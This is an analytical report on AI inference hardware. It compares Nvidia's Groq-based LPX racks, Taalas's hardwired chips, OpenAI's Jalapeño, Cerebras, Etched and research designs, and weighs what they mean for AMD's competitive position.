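On 24 December 2025, Groq announced that it had given Nvidia a non-exclusive licence for its inference technology, which leaves Groq free to license the same technology to others. Its founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff would join Nvidia. Groq would stay independent under a new chief executive and keep its cloud service running. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), Nvidia bought no shares, customer contracts or existing products. The companies' documents therefore support Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology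 Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025), which called the deal a licence, over StorageReview (2026), which wrote that Nvidia acquired Groq.

In Nvidia's accounts, the price is closer to $17 billion, with $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year. Nvidia still owed almost all of the $4 billion in late April (NVIDIA, 2026). Some of the remaining $3 billion may be pay for the staff who moved, which companies usually record later as an expense.

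Nvidia valued Groq's existing technology at $2.5 billion. It recorded the other $14.4 billion, about 85 percent of the total, as goodwill, which it attributed mainly to the workforce and the technology's future development.

Critics see the deal as a takeover because of its emphasis on hiring Groq's people. Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two US senators, wrote to Nvidia's chief executive that his company had "effectively acquired Groq in all but name". They argued that the licence is worth much less to anyone else now that key engineers have left, and that the companies seemed to have structured the deal to avoid a merger review. They also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips until the deal ended the talks. Downing (2026) reports in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* that former engineers have since sued Groq's board, alleging that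 the deal handed Nvidia both the chip design and the team behind it, and that the board kept billions from other shareholders.

In legal terms, Nvidia bought a licence and hired people. Groq seems to have become an Nvidia customer, as it said in August that it would install Nvidia's LPX racks in its own cloud.

### What Nvidia has built

Nvidia presented the LPX rack in March 2026, less than three months after the deal, so Groq had probably finished most of the chip beforehand. Nvidia calls the chip the Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit). The rack has 32 liquid-cooled trays with eight LPUs each. It stands beside the Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's counterpart to Helios. The NVL72 combines 72 Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's Vera processors.

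The table's LPU figures come from Nvidia, and its Rubin GPU figures come from CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU*. The NVL72 totals are 72 times the figures for one GPU.

| | One LPU | LPX rack | One Rubin GPU | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.5 GB SRAM | 128 GB SRAM | 288 GB HBM4 | 20.7 TB HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 150 TB/s | 40,000 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 1,580 TB/s |
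| Time to read all of it once | 3 microseconds | 3 microseconds | 13 milliseconds | 13 milliseconds |

On 24 August, Nvidia announced that the LPX was in full production and that Nebius was the first AI cloud company to adopt it. Groq plans to deploy it with Dell. Nebius was due to install its racks later in 2026, according to a CNBC report cited in Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA (NVDA)’s $20 Billion Groq Bet Goes Live This Year*. It is unclear whether either customer had an LPX rack in service by early December. The Vera Rubin GPU racks are further along. Nvidia also described them as in full production in August, and the cloud company CoreWeave was already connecting its racks with a new Nvidia network.

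ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia buys the current LPUs from Groq and is developing its own. Nvidia doesn't mention this arrangement in its announcements, and the arrangement doesn't fit easily with Groq's description of itself as an adopter of the finished racks.

### How the Groq design works

An LPU has no HBM. It keeps weights, activations and KV caches in SRAM next to its arithmetic circuits, and a large model has to be spread over hundreds of chips. Spreading a model normally adds delay, because the chips must repeatedly combine partial results. The earlier estimate for eight H200s allowed 10 microseconds for each such exchange. Moving the data takes almost none of that time. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations passed between layers come to 8 KB, which the combined links of one LPU could carry in about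 7 nanoseconds. The rest of the time is spent choosing a link, checking that the receiver is ready and resolving conflicts between chips trying to send at the same time.

Groq removes those steps by scheduling everything in advance. A GPU has hardware that selects the next instruction and sets the order of transfers over each link while a program runs. The LPU lacks this hardware and relies on its compiler, the software that translates a model into chip instructions. Before the first request arrives, the compiler schedules every arithmetic unit, memory block and link in the rack to the clock cycle. One chip sends data on a fixed cycle, and the next chip uses it on the cycle when it arrives. A hardware protocol continually corrects the chips' clocks, which would otherwise slowly drift apart.

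The compiler also overlaps calculation with communication. NVIDIA explains that an LPU works on vectors of 320 bytes, so it can send the first 320 results of a matrix multiplication while still computing the rest. Each chip has 96 links to other chips and can relay data to chips it doesn't reach directly.

A fixed schedule works badly for anything the compiler can't predict. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token determines which experts run, and the GPUs don't follow the LPUs' clock. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia puts an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, between the GPUs and LPUs to handle the irregular timing.

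Taalas and Groq both fix the order of operations before any request arrives. Taalas sets it in the chip's metal wiring, while Groq sets it in software, so an operator can switch models on the same Groq chips by loading new weights and a new schedule.

### How many chips a large model needs

Each LPU has 0.5 GB of SRAM, so keeping the weights in SRAM takes many chips, at least the size of the weights divided by 0.5 GB. Nvidia rates the LPU's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. The 4-bit column assumes that the chip can also store weights in 4 bits, which isn't listed in Nvidia's specifications.

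| Model | Rubin GPUs, 8-bit | LPUs, 8-bit | LPUs, 4-bit | Planned Taalas HC2 chips, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 | 62 | 31 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1, 671 billion weights | 3 | 1,342 | 671 | 34 |
| A model with 2 trillion weights | 7 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 100 |

With 8-bit weights, DeepSeek R1 fills more than five LPX racks and the 2-trillion-weight model fills nearly 16, not counting the memory needed to store conversations. Each tray can also hold up to 256 GB of ordinary memory attached to the FPGAs, but reading weights from it for every token would lose the speed that operators buy the rack for.

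Nvidia describes three ways to divide the work, and they differ mainly in what has to fit into SRAM.

With the split Cerebras uses, the GPUs process the prompt and the LPUs do all the decoding, so the LPUs need room for the whole model and every KV cache. Six LPX racks running DeepSeek R1 at 8 bits would have about 97 GB left over for KV caches, enough for 27 conversations of 100,000 tokens each.

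In March, Nvidia gave most prominence to a split inside each layer. The GPUs handle attention and hold the KV cache, while the LPUs handle the large matrices that follow, which are the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. According to *Nvidia Inference* (jianyuh, 2026), the reason for the split is that batching does little for attention. The split barely reduces the number of LPUs needed, since experts make up about 98 percent of DeepSeek R1's weights. Its benefit is that it moves the caches to the GPUs' HBM. The caches for a hundred conversations of 100,000 tokens each would fill the memory of 700 LPUs, but would take up little more than the memory of one Rubin GPU.

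This is the same split that looked weak for a hardwired chip, but it suits Nvidia better because Nvidia is aiming for a lower speed. Its main projection is for a 2-trillion-weight model that generates about 400 tokens per second for each user, or one every 2,500 microseconds. If that model needed as many crossings as DeepSeek R1, 116 per token, at 4 microseconds each, they would take 464 microseconds, less than a fifth of the time available. Taalas's projected 12,000 tokens per second would leave only 83 microseconds per token for both crossings and computation. Nvidia also built the LPU's links, unlike HC1's, for constant traffic between chips.

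In the third arrangement, the LPUs run a small draft model and the GPUs check the tokens it proposes. One LPX rack could hold an 8-billion-weight draft model at 8 bits and the caches for about 900 conversations of 2,000 tokens each, if the caches were also stored in 8 bits. HC1 has room for about three conversations of that length.

A program called Dynamo sends each piece of work to the right processor. Nvidia also divides the requests into small groups to keep both racks busy. ServeTheHome reports that CUDA, Nvidia's counterpart to ROCm, now fully supports the LPU.

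### How much the LPUs add

Nvidia's largest claim is that the pairing generates up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as its older GB200 rack at 400 tokens per second per user, so part of the gain comes from the newer GPUs. Nvidia's revenue estimates show the LPUs' contribution more clearly. Vera Rubin alone would earn up to five times as much per megawatt as the GB200, and Vera Rubin with LPX up to ten times, so adding the LPUs doubles the upper estimate.

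ServeTheHome reports that adding LPUs brings an improvement of up to five times at the highest speeds per user, but that total output per unit of power falls as more of the work moves to them. An operator who can accept slower answers does better with GPUs alone.

Artificial Analysis has tested an LPX system in Nvidia's own data centre, but not with the 2-trillion-weight model. With Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model that uses all its weights for every token, the system generated 3,431 tokens per second after a 100,000-token prompt and 3,382 after a 10,000-token prompt. The length of the prompt hardly affects the speed because the rack reads its SRAM so fast.

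In Nvidia's own test with coding questions, the median rose to 4,767. A chip that runs on a fixed schedule should take the same time for each pass regardless of the text, so the difference suggests Nvidia used speculative decoding, which provides a larger speedup on predictable text such as code. Different ways of counting tokens could explain some of the difference.

### LPX and Taalas compared

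| | Groq 3 LPX | Taalas |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the model | Load new weights and a new timetable | Make new chips, in about two months |
| Weights per chip | 0.5 billion at 8 bits | HC1: 8 billion at 3 or 6 bits. HC2, planned: up to 20 billion at 4 bits |
| Speed for one user | 3,431 tokens per second with Gemma 4 31B | 16,960 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 8B |
| Conversation length shown | 100,000 tokens | 6,144 tokens |
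| Software | CUDA and Dynamo | No published ROCm support |
| Status | Full production, two named customers | HC1 works in a public chatbot; HC2 has not appeared |

The LPX's biggest advantage is in changing models. At an assumed loading rate of 10 GB per second, a tray would replace all its weights in less than half a second. Compiling the timetable for a new model takes additional time, which Nvidia does not specify, but the operator has to do this only once per model.

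Taalas leads just as clearly on density. One HC1 holds as many weights as 16 LPUs storing them at 8 bits each. Some of that advantage comes from HC1's coarser quantization, but it still stores 6 to 12 times as many bits as an LPU. A comparison per square millimetre would be fairer, but Nvidia's specifications don't include the LPU's die area.

The speeds are harder to compare because no published test runs the same model on both. Artificial Analysis's result for Groq with Llama 3.1 8B predates the LPX. In the table, HC1 is about five times as fast as the LPX, but the LPX was running Gemma, which has almost four times as many weights as the Llama model on HC1. Multiplying speed by model size gives about 136 trillion weights applied per second for HC1 and 106 trillion for the LPX, a rough measure that puts HC1's lead for a single user at only about 30 percent. The LPX also maintained its speed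 in a conversation 16 times longer than HC1 can hold. Nvidia and Artificial Analysis found no loss of quality on the LPX, while quantization seems to have reduced HC1's quality considerably.

HC1 does this with one chip, though, while the LPX uses up to 256, so HC1 probably uses far less energy. Nvidia has published no power measurement for the LPX, but Hadidi's comparison puts each Groq tray at 3 kilowatts, which would make 96 kilowatts for a rack. ServeTheHome gives a rack's output with Gemma as 11,000 tokens per second, which works out to about 9 joules per token. HC1 cards in a server use 15 millijoules per token, or 57 after adjusting for the size of the model. The adjusted figure is about 1/150 of the LPX's. This comparison is unfair to the LPX because its conversations were much longer and a rack may be able to produce more than 11,000 tokens per second. Even if the true output were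 ten times higher, HC1 would use about a fifteenth of the energy per token.

The LPX can store KV caches in its own SRAM and in the HBM of the GPUs beside it. AMD could let a later Taalas chip use the HBM of Instinct GPUs in the same way, but only after adding the fast connections that HC1 lacks.

### The GPU racks in each pairing

In both companies' systems, the GPUs handle long prompts and can store the KV caches, so their memory matters most here. AMD's Helios and Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 each have 72 GPUs, but Helios has about 50 percent more HBM (31 TB against 20.7 TB) and about 6 percent more bandwidth. The extra 10 TB could hold the KV caches for nearly 3,000 more DeepSeek R1 conversations of 100,000 tokens each. So AMD would start with an advantage if it split the work within each layer as Nvidia does.

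No outside benchmark supports AMD's claim that its rack produces up to 30 percent more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's. The figure also covers only the GPU half of a combined system, so it doesn't show what a Helios rack with Taalas chips would cost per token or how that would compare with Vera Rubin and LPX. Artificial Analysis's test doesn't verify the claim either, because it measured the speed of one model on the LPX, not the cost of running either GPU rack.

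### Two readings of AMD's position

On a favourable reading, AMD bought a more efficient technique for far less money. Nvidia's $17 billion is about six times the most AMD might pay for Taalas, and 11 times the guaranteed part. AMD also owns Taalas outright, whereas Nvidia licenses technology that Groq could in principle license to others too. To run DeepSeek R1, AMD would need 34 hardwired chips where Nvidia needs hundreds. If HC2 works as planned and large customers keep their models long enough, AMD could offer faster answers with much less hardware and power.

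The price also reflects how developed each design was. Groq's chip was ready for full production eight months after the deal and can run any model that fits. Taalas had only one working chip, built for a small model.

The evidence from 2026 better supports the reading less favourable to AMD, that Nvidia is selling a flexible product while AMD has stated an intention. An outside firm has measured the LPX running a fairly large model with a long conversation, Nvidia has written the software that connects it to the GPUs, and an operator who picks the wrong model can load another. Taalas's efficiency could matter more in the long run, but AMD can't sell it to customers with large models until AMD has a chip that can hold one.

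For now, AMD's nearest equivalent to the LPX is the Cerebras service that already uses Instinct GPUs. It may be slower than the LPX. Nvidia says the LPX was four times as fast as the nearest alternative in the Gemma test, and according to ServeTheHome, that alternative was probably a Cerebras CS-3.

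## Custom inference chips from cloud companies, AI labs and startups

Several of AMD's largest customers also design their own AI chips. AI chips differ in how much of their function is fixed before manufacturing. Chips from Google, Amazon and Microsoft can run almost any model, while a Taalas chip runs only one. OpenAI's Jalapeño and the startup Etched's systems are general inference machines, though both once seemed to fall between these extremes.

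### Programmable chips from Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) and Amazon's Trainium do most of their arithmetic in systolic arrays, which are grids of multipliers. Usually, the chip loads a block of weights into the grid, one per multiplier, and then passes activations through it. Each multiplier adds its product to the sum from one neighbour and passes the result to the next. The chip can apply the loaded block to every token in a batch without fetching the weights again.

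This works well for prefill and large batches, but with a single user, the chip loads each block, uses it for one token and replaces it. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) points out that large grids also waste capacity when a model's matrices don't divide evenly into blocks. For instance, the open model gpt-oss-120b passes 2,880 activations between layers. A grid 256 multipliers wide would need 12 blocks, and three-quarters of the last block would be empty.

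The table covers chips these companies released between November 2025 and January 2026, with AMD's GPU for comparison. The last column shows the simple memory ceiling for one user running Llama 3.1 8B with 16-bit weights on one chip.

| Chip | HBM | Bandwidth | Ceiling, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU, Ironwood | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | 460 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s | 305 |
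| Microsoft Maia 200 | 216 GB | 7 TB/s | 435 |
| AMD MI455X | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s | 1,450 |

None of the three custom chips comes close to HC1's speed for a single user, and their owners didn't design them for that. Google connects up to 9,216 Ironwood chips in one system, which can train a large model or serve it to many users. All three chips compete much more with Instinct GPUs than with Taalas's chips.

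Google runs its Gemini models on TPUs and also rents the chips out. Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of them, and is also the main outside user of Amazon's Trainium chips. Microsoft installed Maia 200 in an Iowa data centre in January 2026 to run its own services and OpenAI's models. But Shan and colleagues wrote in August that Microsoft's and Meta's chip programmes had made little progress, although both companies started well before OpenAI.

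### Cerebras and the limits of fast memory

Cerebras also makes a programmable chip, but it keeps the weights in SRAM. The processor takes up most of a silicon wafer and has an area of 46,225 square millimetres, about 57 times that of HC1. It has about 900,000 small cores, each with its own share of the 44 GB of SRAM. Cerebras puts the total memory bandwidth at 21,000 terabytes per second.

At that rate, the wafer could read all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B in less than a microsecond. But the Cerebras service took about 505 microseconds per token in Artificial Analysis's test, while HC1 takes 59, so reading weights can explain little of the gap. The most likely explanation is that HC1 moves activations over much shorter distances, through circuits that always do the same steps in the same order. Cerebras may also have been serving other customers during the test.

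Larger models must be split across several wafers, with activations passing between them. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* measures Cerebras's public service at 2,940 tokens per second running gpt-oss-120b and puts the system's power at 23 kilowatts.

OpenAI, Cerebras's most important customer for large models, agreed in January 2026 to take 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity. The next month it released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that runs on Cerebras wafers at more than 1,000 tokens per second. Amazon is adding Cerebras systems to its cloud. Cerebras already uses Instinct GPUs for prefill in its own service.

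### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI designed Jalapeño with Broadcom, which turned the design into a manufacturable chip and supplied the networking, and Celestica, which worked on the boards and racks. OpenAI (2026) announced the chip in June and said it should work with all language models. Shan and colleagues watched it run DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss in OpenAI's laboratory, and they say the many press reports that described it as specialised for OpenAI's own models are wrong. The main capability OpenAI gave up in the chip's design was training.

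Jalapeño reduces the delays that occur at every step on a GPU. A GPU's cores reach HBM through a complicated shared memory system that responds slowly, so it works best with large tasks. Jalapeño divides its cores and HBM into slices, so each group of cores reads mostly from nearby memory. A separate network combines their results. The chip's systolic arrays also accept smaller blocks than a TPU's, which suits small batches.

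Each Jalapeño reads 15.4 terabytes per second from its HBM4, about two-thirds of the MI455X's bandwidth. At the reported speed of 10 gigabits per second per pin, that bandwidth requires six memory stacks. They would hold about 216 GB in total if each has the same capacity as AMD's.

In tests with one user, Jalapeño generated over 700 tokens per second with DeepSeek R1, nearly 700 with Kimi K2.5 and about 1,400 with gpt-oss. At 100 tokens per second for each user, it did more than nine times as well as the next best chip. None of these results used speculative decoding. OpenAI supplied all the figures, though Shan and colleagues checked runs in person. The tests used single requests with about 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of answer, so they don't show how the chip handles long sessions with coding agents.

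Judging by the DeepSeek result, hardwiring the weights alone would increase speed only modestly. At 700 tokens per second, each token takes 1.4 milliseconds. If eight chips shared the model at 4 bits, reading the weights would take only about 0.15 milliseconds of that. Removing those reads alone would raise the speed to roughly 780 tokens per second. To run much faster, a hardwired version of a large model would also have to shorten the other delays, as HC1 does for a small model. Taalas has not yet demonstrated this across dozens of connected chips.

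OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, while Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring, in mid-2024. The design went to the factory in November 2025. OpenAI planned its first deployment for the end of 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported in August that only a limited number of systems would be ready by then. Shan and colleagues expect most of the early production in late 2027. It is unclear whether any Jalapeño system was serving customers by early December.

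### OpenAI's case against separate chips

OpenAI decided to run prefill, decode and draft models on the same Jalapeño chips. Its reasons for doing so count against nearly every system AMD could build from Instinct GPUs and Taalas chips.

OpenAI's main concern, as others have also said, is that splitting prefill from decode leaves some chips idle when the balance between prompts and answers shifts. That balance has changed a lot as people moved from chatbots to agents. With a single type of chip, any machine can take the next request. Shan and colleagues, like Cerebras's Wang, accept that separate chips can still be better when demand is large and stable.

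The argument is weaker for draft models. OpenAI's engineers worry that the time taken to send drafts between chips could cancel the gain, but a draft of eight tokens is only a few bytes. Even if the link and its software added 50 microseconds to each check, a 1.4-millisecond pass would take less than 4 percent longer. HC1's drafting time, about half a millisecond for eight tokens, would matter more.

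OpenAI's Jalapeño chip could affect Cerebras sooner than AMD. OpenAI owns the design, and engineers have shown the chip running GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark at 1.2 milliseconds per token, or about 830 tokens per second. That is not far below the model's speed on Cerebras wafers. For now, OpenAI expects to need both Jalapeño and Cerebras chips. Richard Ho, who leads its hardware work, told Axios that Jalapeño, Cerebras, Nvidia and AMD are all part of its supply.

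### Etched moves towards general chips

Etched, based in San Jose, became known for Sohu, a chip with the transformer, the structure behind most language models, built into its circuits. Sohu would have run transformers with new weights, but not other kinds of model. *Jane Street Leads Etched’s $700 Million Round at a $21 Billion Mark* (2026) reports that Etched has since given up that approach. According to Converge Digest, Etched's first chip runs DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, as well as Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

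Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) describes the company's current product, a rack-scale system that uses two main techniques. For high total output, the arithmetic circuits run at less than half the usual voltage. The energy per switch is proportional to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts it to about a quarter. Circuits are slower at low voltage, but more of them fit within the same power budget. Etched says its chips can sustain more than 80 percent of their peak arithmetic speed without overheating. For fast answers, the system combines HBM and SRAM into a pool that all the chips can reach quickly.

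The trading firm Jane Street received Etched's first rack in August 2026. *Etched raises $700M at a $21B valuation led by Jane Street* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the firm also led a $700 million investment in Etched, 26 days after the previous funding round. StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $700 Million at a $21 Billion Valuation* says Jane Street is putting the rack into production and that Etched has more than $1 billion in customer contracts. One rack at an investor's site is weak evidence of how well the system works, and Etched has not published its speed on any named model.

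Whatever Etched's reasons for changing direction, the change is relevant to AMD because new models increasingly depart from the standard transformer. Kimi K3, for example, uses linear attention in most of its layers, so a chip restricted to ordinary attention might not have been able to run it. Each Taalas chip avoids this problem because its model never changes, but the reusable base has to support the structure of whatever model comes next.

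### Exstill keeps the architecture fixed

Exstill is still pursuing the middle approach that Etched left. Its planned chip fixes the structure of one small model but lets the owner load new weights. The version designed together with its model would serve twelve users at 19,921 tokens per second each and draw 125 watts. Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that this 1.7-billion-weight model predicts text nearly as well as the quantized Llama in HC1. If they are right, the chip would use less power than HC1 and serve twelve conversations of 16,000 tokens at similar quality, while HC1 holds one of about 6,000.

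Using the circuit simulations behind those figures, Manohararajah and Thangarasa calculate that one 8-bit multiplication and addition takes 246 femtojoules in a 5-nanometre-class process. At that rate, the arithmetic for HC1's 8 billion weights would take about 2 millijoules per token, whereas HC1 uses about 12 millijoules. Its coarser weights should need even less arithmetic energy, so Taalas has plenty of room to reduce energy use.

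Exstill proposes four jobs for its chip: drafting for a large model, checking prompts and answers for safety, choosing an agent's next action and answering financial questions. In simulation, its draft models speed up large open models by up to 6.6 times for a single user. A new large model would require retraining the draft model, but the operator could load the retrained model onto the same chip, which wouldn't be possible with a hardwired card.

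### Has anyone else hardwired a language model?

Taalas appears to be the only company with a working chip that has model weights fixed in the silicon. Pai compared a dozen earlier designs in August 2026, and Taalas's HC1 was the only such chip that had been manufactured. Several research groups have tested parts of the idea in simulation and published their designs.

The most ambitious is *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, from researchers in China, which spreads gpt-oss-120b over 16 chips. It saves multipliers in a different way from the one Taalas's patents suggest. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so many of the 2,880 inputs to each output share the same weight. The wiring brings those inputs together, and the chip adds them before multiplying:

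a × x₁ + a × x₂ + a × x₃ = a × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

Each output then needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. The upper metal layers store the weights, and all 16 chips can share 60 of their 70 mask layers.

Each chip would hold about 7.5 billion weights on 827 square millimetres, almost the same density as HC1. Two teams reached similar figures with different circuits, which makes Taalas's specification more believable. HC2 looks demanding by comparison, because 20 billion weights per chip would be nearly three times what this design fits in a 5-nanometre process.

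The paper's headline speed of 249,960 tokens per second is 85 times the Cerebras figure, but it is the combined total for up to 216 simultaneous conversations. With all 216 running, each gets about 1,160 tokens per second, well below the 2,940 that a single Cerebras user received. The paper also claims 5,555 times the output of an Nvidia H100, based on a result of only 45 tokens per second for the GPU. The model uses about 5 billion weights per token, so the H100's memory bandwidth would allow roughly 1,000 tokens per second for one user, and batching would raise the total further.

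The paper estimates that the hardwired weights use only a quarter of each chip's 308 watts, and that most of the rest goes to the on-chip KV cache, the HBM connection and the links to other chips. Taalas has no HBM to power, but its large-model systems will still have to store conversations and move activations. HC1's low power use with a small model is therefore a poor guide to how much HC2 will need.

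These costs roughly match the earlier assumptions for Taalas. Changing the weights on all 16 chips would require $36.9 million in masks, or about $2.3 million per chip, with roughly ten layers changed. Taalas changes only two layers, so $1 million per chip looks reasonable. A complete first design would cost far more, an estimated $38 million for an 8-billion-weight Llama and $353 million for a model the size of DeepSeek R1. The Llama figure is close to the $30 million Taalas spent to launch HC1.

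Other groups aim at phones and small devices, where nobody needs to serve hundreds of users:

- Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BitROM*, store two weights in each transistor by limiting them to −1, 0 and 1. They keep the KV cache in a dense form of memory on the same chip. Pai found that the two-weight cell doesn't work economically in an older 130-nanometre process.
- *ROMA* (2025) puts a low-precision base model in ROM and uses SRAM for LoRA adapters and the KV cache, the same division that Taalas uses.
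- *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* replaces general multipliers with circuits for one fixed weight each, and estimates that this makes each arithmetic unit 4.85 times smaller.
- *TOM* (2026) turns three-valued weights into ordinary logic circuits. Pai notes that its results come from simulation.

Together these designs support the claim that fixed weights save area and energy. They provide little evidence on whether customers will accept a fixed model or whether dozens of hardwired chips can work together, two of the questions that matter most to AMD. Pai's test chips, due in 2027, will add a second piece of physical evidence, but on a far smaller scale than HC1.

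### What AMD could offer companies with their own chips

OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta design chips, and Anthropic confirmed in August that it is looking into building one, according to Axios. All four have still agreed to buy Instinct GPUs. They need more computing power than any one supplier can provide, and different chips suit different work. In AMD's announcement of its deal with Anthropic, Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said that using varied hardware lets the company "map the right workloads to the right hardware".

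AMD already earns money from some custom inference systems. Shan and colleagues report that each tray of eight Jalapeño chips has a host computer with two of AMD's EPYC processors. That is one processor for every four accelerators, the same ratio as in Helios. AMD can therefore still sell processors for OpenAI's systems when OpenAI installs Jalapeño instead of Instinct GPUs.

With Taalas, AMD could also sell these customers chips hardwired with their own models. The Next Platform suggested in February that OpenAI or Anthropic might order such chips. The attraction would be faster development. OpenAI started hiring for Jalapeño in 2024 and will get most of its early chips in late 2027, whereas Taalas already has a base design and says it needs two months to add a model. AMD could supply the finished cards with racks, host processors and eventually ROCm support, so the customer would not need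 a chip team. AMD already does similar work designing the processors in Sony's and Microsoft's game consoles, but it hasn't offered to make hardwired chips for anyone.

Meta looks like the most natural large customer. It has already ordered a custom AMD GPU, its own chip programme has gone slowly, and it publishes the weights of some of its models, so secrecy would be less of an obstacle. Meta would still have to choose a model it expected to run at high volume for a year or more.

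A lab that keeps its best model secret might hardwire only a small one, such as a draft model or a safety filter, because giving AMD those weights would be much less risky. But the lab would have to update a draft model as the large model changes, and retrain a safety filter when people find new ways around it. An adapter could handle small updates, so a filter with a stable base is the better candidate.

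### Why they might decline

AMD's two-month schedule is less attractive to a company that already owns a programmable chip. OpenAI can load its next model's weights onto its existing Jalapeño chips and start serving the model while a hardwired version would still be in manufacturing.

These companies have also committed to other partners. In April, Google extended its chip collaboration with Broadcom to 2031, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026). OpenAI is well into its second chip and has begun planning a third. Broadcom helps customers build their own designs and doesn't sell a competing GPU. Customers who chose AMD would depend on a company whose main AI product their chips are meant to replace, and they would have to trust it with their model weights.

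Coding agents also weaken the argument for hardwired chips based on how little software they need. Programming a new accelerator used to take large teams years. When OpenAI first tested DeepSeek's R1 on Jalapeño, it had no routines for the model's type of attention, and its Codex agent wrote them without help from the company's kernel engineers. Further tuning more than doubled the chip's output at some speeds in less than two weeks. Such work keeps improving a programmable chip after installation, while most of a hardwired chip's performance is fixed during manufacturing.

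Energy use is the better selling point. Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI is short of electricity for its data centres rather than money or floor space, so it judges chips by tokens per megawatt. In simulation, the Chinese design for gpt-oss-120b uses about 28 millijoules per token, and that model is 15 times the size of the one on HC1. A real product might use several times as much energy and still appeal to a company that can't get more power. AMD would have to demonstrate low energy use with a large model on working chips, and by then it would be competing with Jalapeño's successors.

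Companies without chip teams have fewer alternatives. Oracle and many smaller cloud providers serve open models and buy all their accelerators from other companies. Few of them could keep 10,000 hardwired cards busy with a single model, but AMD could make one chip for a popular open model and sell it to all of them, which would spread the cost of the masks. AMD, rather than its customers, would then have to choose the model, and it would be left with unsold cards if it chose badly.
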